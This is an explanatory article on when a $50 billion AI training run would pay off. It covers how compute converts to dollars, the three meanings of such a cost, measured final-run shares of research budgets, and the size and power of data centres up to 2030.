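# When $50 billion AI training runs become worth paying for, and how smaller runs decide it

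## Why the cost of a training run became a forecasting question

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model, in which thousands of specialised chips process a body of data, usually for weeks or months. The cost of frontier runs, which produce the most capable models of their day, has risen quickly. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, gave an outside estimate of over $4.6 million for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For GPT-4, released three years later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said only that it cost more than $100 million. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by over 100 independent experts, put current frontier runs at about $500 million in computing alone and the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion.

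A $50 billion run would cost a hundred times that $500 million. Before spending that much, a company needs reason to think the model will earn the money back. The model doesn't exist yet, so a decision that was once a matter of engineering budgets now depends on a forecast.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives text (and often images or sound) in small pieces called tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make similar predictions slightly better. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, because these help it predict text. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures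 how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

The unit for all this work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a run is its training compute. (FLOP/s, with the "per second", is the speed of a chip, and people often confuse the two.) A standard approximation, which *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning, connects compute to the size of the model and of the data:

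training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Running the model on a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about 4 more. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some eighty times as much. That was the largest run for which it had an estimate in mid-2026. Costs climb steeply because compute is proportional to both N and D. A developer that makes the model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data needs a hundred times the compute.

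Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, a checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. RL uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token the model writes in its attempts, and about 6 for every token the developer then trains on. Failed attempts therefore cost money too. Suppose the model makes ten attempts of equal length and the developer trains on one of them. Writing the ten takes 20 units of compute and training on the one takes 6, so writing the attempts uses more than three quarters of the compute.

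Inference means running a model after training, which takes the same 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A chatbot uses inference when it plans a trip for someone, and so does an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programmer's test suite. Customers pay for the answers and finished work that inference produces, and the developer has to recover the cost of training from what is left after paying for the inference chips.

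### Why developers expect more compute to give better models

The expectation rests on a pattern that researchers found in small models. When a developer raises training compute tenfold, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount. A scaling law is a formula for this relationship, fitted to small runs and then extended to larger ones. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked on the early measurements at OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, he recalled that his group had observed the trends on models costing $1,000 or $10,000 and had forecast that they would hold for models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. A $10 billion model would cost at least a million times as much as the models they had measured. Much of the forecast has since proved correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*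 found that the relationship had held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and that developers and investors use it to guide major investments.

A scaling law is an observed pattern, without proof, that could fail at a scale nobody has tried. It also doesn't predict what buyers care about. In June 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, which hardly matters to users. Users care about new abilities, they argued, and no law governs when those appear. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws implied, but OpenAI still discontinued it.

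The objection is logically sound, but models have kept gaining new abilities. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. This is good evidence that progress continued, but weaker evidence that larger pretraining runs caused it. The faster gains began when developers put more compute into RL and inference, and the index measures progress per year, whereas a buyer of a $50 billion run wants to know about progress per dollar.

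### The forecasts of 2024

By the spring of 2024, the rise in training costs was noticeable enough that people were extrapolating it and worrying. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Meyer that costs were roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI's median projection for the hardware cost of the most expensive model reached $140 billion by 2030, which Sevilla himself called a naive extrapolation. A year earlier, Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, had warned that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than the entire GDP of the United States by the mid-2030s. He expected something to stop the trend before then, since even a run costing 1% of GDP would make sense only if the resulting model were very capable.

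Amodei expected the trend to run on for a while. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), an interview that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund published on 26 June 2024, he put the cost of an existing model at $100 million and that of models then in training at something more like $1 billion. He thought that $10 billion or $100 billion would come in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. If algorithms and chips also kept improving, he saw a good chance that models would by then be better than most humans at most things. The interviewer remarked that Anthropic did not have that kind of money. It had raised a little over $8 billion in its whole existence, Amodei replied, so about the price of one such model. (The constraint has since loosened a great deal. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute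 and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 alone.)

Amodei did not specify whether his forecast was for the cost of a training run or the cost of the computing system used for it. Ten days later, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, estimated in *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)* that $1 billion would build a system of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while renting that system for an 80-day run would cost about $100 million. The same project could therefore be described by either figure. Amodei's forecast was too fast if it referred to the cost of a run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run on the chart is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The forecast has held up fairly well if it referred to the cost of a system, since the largest data centres are now approaching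 one gigawatt, and a data centre of that size needs about $38 billion up front.

Nesov had already argued in June 2024 that money would limit scaling long before energy did. He was replying online to someone who thought that energy costs might hold scaling back. He said energy is a local problem for a developer that wants one huge data centre quickly, but if a developer can spread training over many sites, only the world's total supply matters. He put that supply at about 20,000 gigawatts and said the chips to use even 1% of it would cost trillions of dollars. The prices in his July post support this estimate, giving a total of roughly $5 trillion.

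He thought the crux for scaling beyond $10 billion to $50 billion was "whether systems with currently-reasonable cost keep getting sufficiently more useful". "Currently-reasonable cost" is important because the evidence for an enormous run has to come from models that a developer can already afford. His examples were agents that read a discussion of a bug or proposed feature and prepare the code change, or that repair a failing build (the automatic process that assembles and tests a program). These are good examples because employers already pay engineers to do these jobs, so the work has a market price, and tests can catch many of the failures.

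Nesov's forum comment was only a few sentences long and offered no data, but it identified what to watch. In mid-2024 such agents were mostly a prospect; two years later they were ordinary. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), its coding agent Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens that models generated each week for the company's own staff. This shows that such agents are useful to at least one company, but whether they are useful enough to pay for a $50 billion run depends on how much outside customers will spend.

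### From a small run to the next system

Together, these arguments link three claims: small runs predict how good a larger model will be, the larger model earns money, and its earnings justify the next system. A developer that makes a go-ahead decision, the choice to pay for a larger run or system based on the results of smaller ones, is betting that all three hold. A model may reach exactly the loss its makers predicted but attract few buyers at its price, or it may sell well but bring in too little to cover a successor that costs several times as much. The economic threshold at issue here differs from the FLOP limits in AI laws, which trigger legal duties once a model's training compute passes a set amount, whether or not the model earns any money.

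In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote that compute leads to stronger models, which lead to wider adoption, which brings in revenue that "funds the next wave of compute and innovation". As evidence, she reported that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to over $20 billion.

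The match is striking, but it doesn't show that training pays, because the capacity includes the chips that serve customers. A company with ten times the customers needs far more of those chips even if its latest training run didn't improve the model, and a company with ten times the revenue can afford more of everything. Testing the chain would require separating the compute used to improve the models from the compute used to serve them, which Friar's figures don't do.

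Amodei argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that cheaper training leads developers to spend more. He was speaking shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a capable model at a low price. He said the cost of reaching any given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, but spending was rising about tenfold because developers put the savings into smarter models that were worth more. Epoch AI reports much slower growth in training costs, at 3.5-fold a year. Amodei's argument assumes that customers will keep paying more for a smarter model, which is also Nesov's crux.

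Anthropic and OpenAI also have to commit money before they know how well the larger model will sell. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei sizes Anthropic's data-centre commitments according to the revenue he expects when the buildings are ready, one to two years later. OpenAI says it uses technical and commercial milestones to help decide when its projects advance, and it too has to plan years ahead of need.

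How soon anyone faces a $50 billion decision depends on how fast training costs grow, and estimates differ. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a run would rise from $500 million at the end of 2025 to $50 billion during 2029. (Compute grows faster than cost, about fivefold a year, because each dollar also buys about 50% more chip performance every year.) The estimates that Poleg charts show slower growth. The most expensive known run costs about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, which is closer to a doubling each year and would put the $50 billion run in about 2032. Developers publish little about their costs, so the chart may be missing the most expensive runs. Nesov later estimated, in *Slowdown After 2028*, that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

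## What a $50 billion training run means, and what runs cost now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. No known training run has cost a fiftieth of that. The $50 billion covers all of OpenAI's chip use for the year, including answering customers and testing small models, while a training run uses some of those chips for a few months.

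People use "a $50 billion training run" to refer to at least three different costs. The system cost is what someone pays to build the chips, network, buildings and power supply used together on a run. The run cost is the share of the system cost, or the rent, for the months of one run, plus electricity. Research compute is what a developer spends in a year on computing to make models, including experiments and discarded attempts but not serving customers. The size of the run varies more than tenfold depending on which of these costs is $50 billion.

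### How dollars convert to FLOP

The conversion fits on one line:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is a chip's speed when it never has to wait for data from memory or results from other chips. Real chips wait a lot, and utilisation is the fraction of the peak that goes into useful training. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov assumed a utilisation of 40% and a run of 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds. He put the price of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at about $4 million in 2025, including its share of the network, building and power supply. That is about $55,000 per chip, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

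At that price, $50 billion buys a system of about 909,000 chips. In 3.5 months it can perform

909,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (9.2 × 10^6) ≈ 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP

or about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

According to Nesov, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 A100 chips, using about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By his figures, the leading systems of 2024 had around 100,000 of the newer H100s, cost $4 billion to $5 billion and could support a run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. For 2026, he expected OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, to hold 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and cost $22 billion to $28 billion, enough for a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A $50 billion system would cost about twice as much as the Abilene site.

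Two of the inputs are less certain than they look. The first is utilisation, which falls in reinforcement learning (RL) because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts, and chips do that less efficiently than they process training text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL (their appendix has an even lower range for RL, 1% to 10%). If a developer gave half of the 3.5 months to RL at 10% utilisation, the $50 billion system would deliver about 5 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^27 for the same money.

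The other is the number format. Chips calculate faster when they use less precise numbers, so the same chip has several peak speeds. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Estimates of how many FLOP a system will perform can therefore differ by a factor of two or four, depending on the format assumed. The calculations here use 16-bit speeds.

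### The same $50 billion, three ways

The owner of a $50 billion system can keep using it after the run ends. Suppose the owner writes it off in equal parts over five years. A run of 3.5 months uses 3.5 of those 60 months, or 5.8% of the system's life, and so costs $2.9 billion. Epoch AI puts operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data centre that cost $38 billion to build. In proportion, operating expenses for this run would be about $0.35 billion, bringing the total to a little over $3 billion.

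For the run itself to cost $50 billion, the sum has to go the other way. If $50 billion is 5.8% of the system's price, the system costs about $860 billion, or about $770 billion if the $50 billion also has to cover operating expenses. Call it $0.8 trillion. Such a system would have some 14 million to 16 million Blackwells and would deliver a little over 10^29 FLOP. Nesov reached almost the same system cost by another route: he extended the growth in the price of training systems to 2030 and got $770 billion. (By 2030 the money would buy more. If chips keep improving by about 1.4-fold a year per dollar, as he assumed, $0.8 trillion would get nearly four times the compute that it gets at Blackwell prices.)

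Spending $50 billion on research compute in a year falls in between. It would pay for a full year's use of about $220 billion worth of systems, but most of that use would go to experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs, which produced the released models, took about 10% to 23% of research compute at three companies. At those shares, $5 billion to $11 billion of the $50 billion would go to final runs. If the developer spent all of that on one model, the run would reach 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

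| What costs $50 billion | Systems needed | Cost of the final run | Compute of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training system | $50 billion | about $3 billion | about 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A year's research compute | about $220 billion | $5–11 billion | 1–3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| The run itself | about $0.8 trillion | $50 billion | a little over 10^29 FLOP |

The cost of a run depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If the owner writes them off over three years instead of five, because newer chips make them uneconomic sooner, the run on the $50 billion system costs $4.9 billion before operating expenses. A $50 billion run then needs a system costing only about $510 billion, but it delivers less computation, about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, because each chip-hour costs more.

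A six-month run on the $50 billion system costs $5 billion and delivers 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. A run that itself costs $50 billion would need a $500 billion system for six months or a $250 billion system for a year. Both would deliver the same compute, since the developer is in effect buying chip-hours. A developer willing to wait could therefore reach 10^29 FLOP with a much smaller system, but the model would come out later and its design would be older by then.

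The risk differs too. If a run on a $50 billion system fails, the developer loses about $3 billion and several months but keeps the chips, whereas a failed $50 billion run loses the full $50 billion. This difference matters a great deal to investors when a company says it is prepared to spend $50 billion on training, because the company could mean either.

### How researchers price a run

Developers seldom publish what a run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. The standard method comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, an Epoch AI study of 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each model, they worked out the number of chips and the length of the run from the developer's disclosures or credible reports. They multiplied the chip-hours by a depreciated hardware cost, added 23%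 for the network that links the chips, and then added the cost of energy. The five-year write-off above is a simplified version of this method. Google's models were harder to price because Google trains on chips it designs itself, so the researchers had to estimate what those chips cost to produce.

By this method, the cost of the final training run for a frontier model had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's newer trend is 3.5-fold a year. At the older rate, the first $50 billion run would come in early 2031 instead of 2029.

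They also priced the same runs at cloud rents. Costs grew at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold a year, but were about twice as high on average, since rent also has to cover the cloud company's margin and its idle chips. Nesov's 2024 prices show a similar gap. He priced an 80-day run on a $1 billion system at $100 million in rent, while writing off the system over five years would put the run's cost at $44 million. If the ratio still holds, the $3 billion run on a $50 billion system would cost about $6 billion on rented chips.

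Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, counting experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of the cost, research staff (including their equity) 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. Staff cannot still be a third of the total when compute costs tens of billions of dollars and a company has a few thousand employees. But energy still costs little compared with hardware. On Epoch AI's figures for the one-gigawatt data centre, five years of operating expenses, including energy, come to about a tenth of the total cost.

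GPT-4.5 shows how far apart the three costs can be for one model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. That puts the cost of the run between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $400 million. At Nesov's all-in price of about $45,000 per H100, the system cost $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion, but OpenAI rented it from Microsoft rather than buying it. OpenAI's research compute for all of 2024 cost about $5 billion.

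### The size of runs in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the largest estimated training compute of any released model. Its training took almost 10^27 operations, over 50 million times as many as GPT-1 needed in 2018, according to an October New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates and cited in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). That total is about twice the estimate for Grok 4 and about an eighth of what a $50 billion system could deliver in 3.5 months.

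The number is at least physically plausible. In September, the Japanese games writer ずんこ。 (2026) reported in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. If those were Blackwells running at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. The system would have cost $5.5 billion to buy, and the run would have cost about $400 million, or perhaps $800 million at cloud rental prices. Epoch AI may have started from the same chip count, so this isn't independent confirmation. But the calculation suggests that even the largest run of 2026 cost around 1% of $50 billion.

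Anthropic's runs appear to be smaller still. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used at most 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less.

Readers asked whether he was counting only pretraining. According to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes RL and the rest of post-training. But it may not cover the largest models. Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" is consistent with a higher figure for Mythos and Fable, the biggest Claude models, and probably for Opus 5.5, which is one size down. So 10^26 FLOP is a ceiling for the typical Claude release of 2026, and Anthropic's largest run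 could be several times bigger.

Anthropic had a reason to publish the number, because it supports the company's argument, made since June 2026, that laws which single out large developers by training compute should use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. Even so, a developer's own count is better evidence than an outsider's estimate, and this one shows how such estimates can go wrong. *My picture of the present in AI*, a typical example, started from 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation of their 8-bit speed. That gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so it suggested about 10^27 for Mythos. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is the compute a company could have used if it had given all those chips to one run, and Anthropic may well have had better uses for them.

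After the disclosure, Nesov halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also lowered his guess for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to 1.5 × 10^27. Part of that reduction comes from counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $600 million on Blackwells that the developer owned. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra was also made by an outsider, and it could be too high as well.

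Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), he explained the compute figures by saying that better algorithms have contributed so much to recent progress that a run's total FLOP has become a poor guide to how capable the model is. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

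If he is right, a $50 billion run may be the wrong thing to wait for. At the prices above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $40 million on a developer's own Blackwells and about $140 million on H100s rented at $2 an hour. Both figures would be higher if much of the compute went to RL at low utilisation. But his claim is that a small run can keep a developer at the frontier, which doesn't settle what the same algorithms would achieve with a hundred times the compute. Anthropic itself evidently wants larger runs, since Nesov's estimate is for a large Anthropic run that was delayed. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and RL still need huge amounts of it.

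### What the final run leaves out

Denain and Wu were able to measure how much compute goes elsewhere because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both had also published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate the FLOP in each final run. Denain and Wu converted those into dollars with the earlier formula turned around:

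run cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and matched each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, because developers pay for a model months before releasing it. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs to see how much the result changed.

Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent, and 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. The rest went on experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The shares are strikingly close, given that OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

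Each percentage has a wide margin of error, though. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. OpenAI's total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess that OpenAI was spreading part of its research bill over two years. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, the top of its range, that run would have taken just under a quarter of the research compute.

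These are also shares of spending. Final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher, because a dollar spent on a final run tends to buy more FLOP than a dollar spent on experiments. Experiments waste more chip time because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and chips sit idle between tests, whereas engineers prepare a final run carefully to keep the hardware busy.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs, because they can copy what has worked for the leaders and skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show which is the exception. A leader has to pay for experiments to learn how to train the model before it can start a $50 billion run with any confidence. If the old proportions held, those experiments would cost several times as much as the run.

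### Why company budgets reached $50 billion first

Company spending has grown rapidly. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) estimates that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute, out of $9.7 billion in total. The 2025 figures are approximate because Epoch AI drew on press reports of Anthropic's own optimistic projections. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, which is more than its estimated total spending in 2025 and close to $40 billion at an annual rate.

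OpenAI's compute spending started from a higher base than Anthropic's and has grown about threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion for inference. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is $50 billion.

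Much of this money goes on serving customers, and Anthropic has been short of chips to do it. According to the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term compute that cost considerably more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, and the total bill rose to 58% of revenue from 48% a quarter earlier. This shortage also makes training more expensive than the write-off method suggests, because the company can't sell the chip-hours it uses for training to customers and may have to replace them at the short-term price.

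A developer can spend its research budget on hundreds of experiments or on one enormous run. If an experiment finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, every later run benefits, while doubling the size of a run improves only one model. A very large model is also expensive to run, because each extra parameter adds to the cost of every answer. Nesov noted that developers often train a smaller model for longer than would be ideal for the training budget alone, because they save on inference afterwards.

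The 909,000 Blackwells in a $50 billion training system equal about 2.3 million H100s in computing speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the data-centre capacity that OpenAI has disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI was probably the best-supplied of the leading developers at the end of 2025. The system would therefore have been larger than all the computing OpenAI then had, which was spread over many sites and mostly busy with other work. The 100,000 chips reported for GPT-6 Astra, if they were Blackwells, would have been about 15% of OpenAI's total.

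The gap between the budget and the cost of a run is even greater at Anthropic, which spent about $108 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A run of 10^26 FLOP on rented H100s would cost $140 million, less than a day and a half of that spending. Even if RL tripled the cost, it would equal less than four days of spending.

Budgets will have to grow much larger before a single run costs $50 billion, unless developers change how they divide their compute. In 2024, final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending, including inference. At that proportion, spending $50 billion on final runs would imply a compute budget of about $700 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 total about $448 billion, according to the securities filing described in Rubio-Licht (2026), *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. A developer that was sure of the result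 could give one run much more than 7%. But the leading companies can already afford a $50 billion system with a $3 billion run on it.

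## How large a training run could physically be

A company that can afford a $50 billion system still needs electricity and chips for it, and enough data to make a run worthwhile. In December 2024, Nesov described training systems growing in steps, each with several times the power of the last. In 2025, he revised the costs in *Slowdown After 2028*. The table combines both sets of figures. The costs are for whole systems, and the compute is for one run of 3.5 to 4 months at 40% utilisation.

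| Level | Chips | Power | System cost | FLOP per run | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 100,000 H100s | 150 MW | $4–5 billion | 3–4 × 10^26 | 2024 |
| 1 GW | 400,000–700,000 Blackwells | about 1 GW | first $30–50 billion, later $22–28 billion (Abilene) | 4–5 × 10^27 | 2025–2026 |
| 5 GW | newer chips equal to 15 million H100s | about 5 GW | first $100–200 billion, later $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 | late 2027–2028 |

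### What companies had built by late 2026

Developers reached the 100,000-chip level on schedule. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, and converts their chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their speed. By its count, xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Epoch AI lists the site's power on the same date as 139 megawatts, close to Nesov's 150. The training runs matched too. *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that reproduces Epoch AI's model estimates, lists about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3 and 4 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

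The largest AI data centers reached about a gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, lists New Carlisle first, at 1,037 megawatts. Amazon owns that site and Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site is third at 824. These figures cover only IT power, the capacity for the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40%, so each site needs roughly a gigawatt or more in total. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the ranking could easily be wrong, but the approximate size of the sites is not in much doubt.

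The forecast in Nesov's 2024 post was a little early, since the record at the end of 2025 was still 626 megawatts. His 2025 forecast for Abilene was more accurate. In January 2026, Epoch AI recorded 250,000 H100-equivalents there on 211 megawatts. At that ratio, 824 megawatts would support about 980,000 H100-equivalents, or 390,000 Blackwells, just under the 400,000 to 500,000 he expected.

A gigawatt has turned out to cost more than Nesov's revised figure, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts a 1 GW campus at about $41 billion. At Epoch AI's price, $50 billion buys 1.14 GW of server power, enough for about 540,000 Blackwells instead of the 909,000 that Nesov's rack price implies. One run would then deliver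 about 5 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^27. New Carlisle is therefore already close to the size of a $50 billion system, although it seems to have cost less. Tech Jack Solutions reported in May that Epoch AI had tracked the site's cost at $35 billion.

No known run has used a whole site of this size. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest run at just over 100 megawatts as of August 2026. Owners divide their sites among many jobs and sometimes several companies. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, for example.

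Nobody has built a 5 GW site. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW of IT power in 2028, or about 3 GW in total. Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction hasn't started, and some of those are far larger. OpenAI has agreed to lease a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, Deutscher (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. SpaceX has proposed a site of up to 6 GW in Arizona, which Elon Musk named Colossus 3 in late November.

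### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, examined four possible limits on this growth and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It considered only technical feasibility, not whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

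| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the run | set by chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

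The forecast was that training compute would keep growing about fourfold a year, and so far it has. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Fourfold growth from there gives about 8 × 10^26 by September 2026, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is almost 10^27. A run of that size is too small to test any of the limits in the table, the lowest of which is ten times higher.

### Power at one site

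Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on the size of training runs. Llama 3.1 used 16,000 H100s at about 1,700 watts each, including their share of networking and cooling, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, developers to double efficiency again by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

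Nesov's estimate for 5 GW is lower than Epoch AI's, at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, mostly because he counted 16-bit operations over 3.5 months, while Epoch AI counted 8-bit operations over about seven months. Adjusting for both differences multiplies his figure by four, to 2 × 10^29. Epoch AI's 2030 run is therefore close in size to the run that would itself cost $50 billion, which delivers a little over 10^29 FLOP at 16 bits.

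The low end of the campus forecast has already come true, about four years early. Sites now under construction will pass 2 GW in 2028. Epoch AI thought no power station already planned in the United States could supply a data centre of more than 3 GW on the same site by 2030, because the most recent stations of that size had taken around five years to build.

Developers have responded by planning their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 GW of gas capacity that data centres plan for their own supply. The largest campuses proposed in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Developers may never build much of this capacity. Colossus 3 shows what can hold up such a plan. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX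 cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, that gas turbines may have to fill the gap in supply, and that Arizona's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote.

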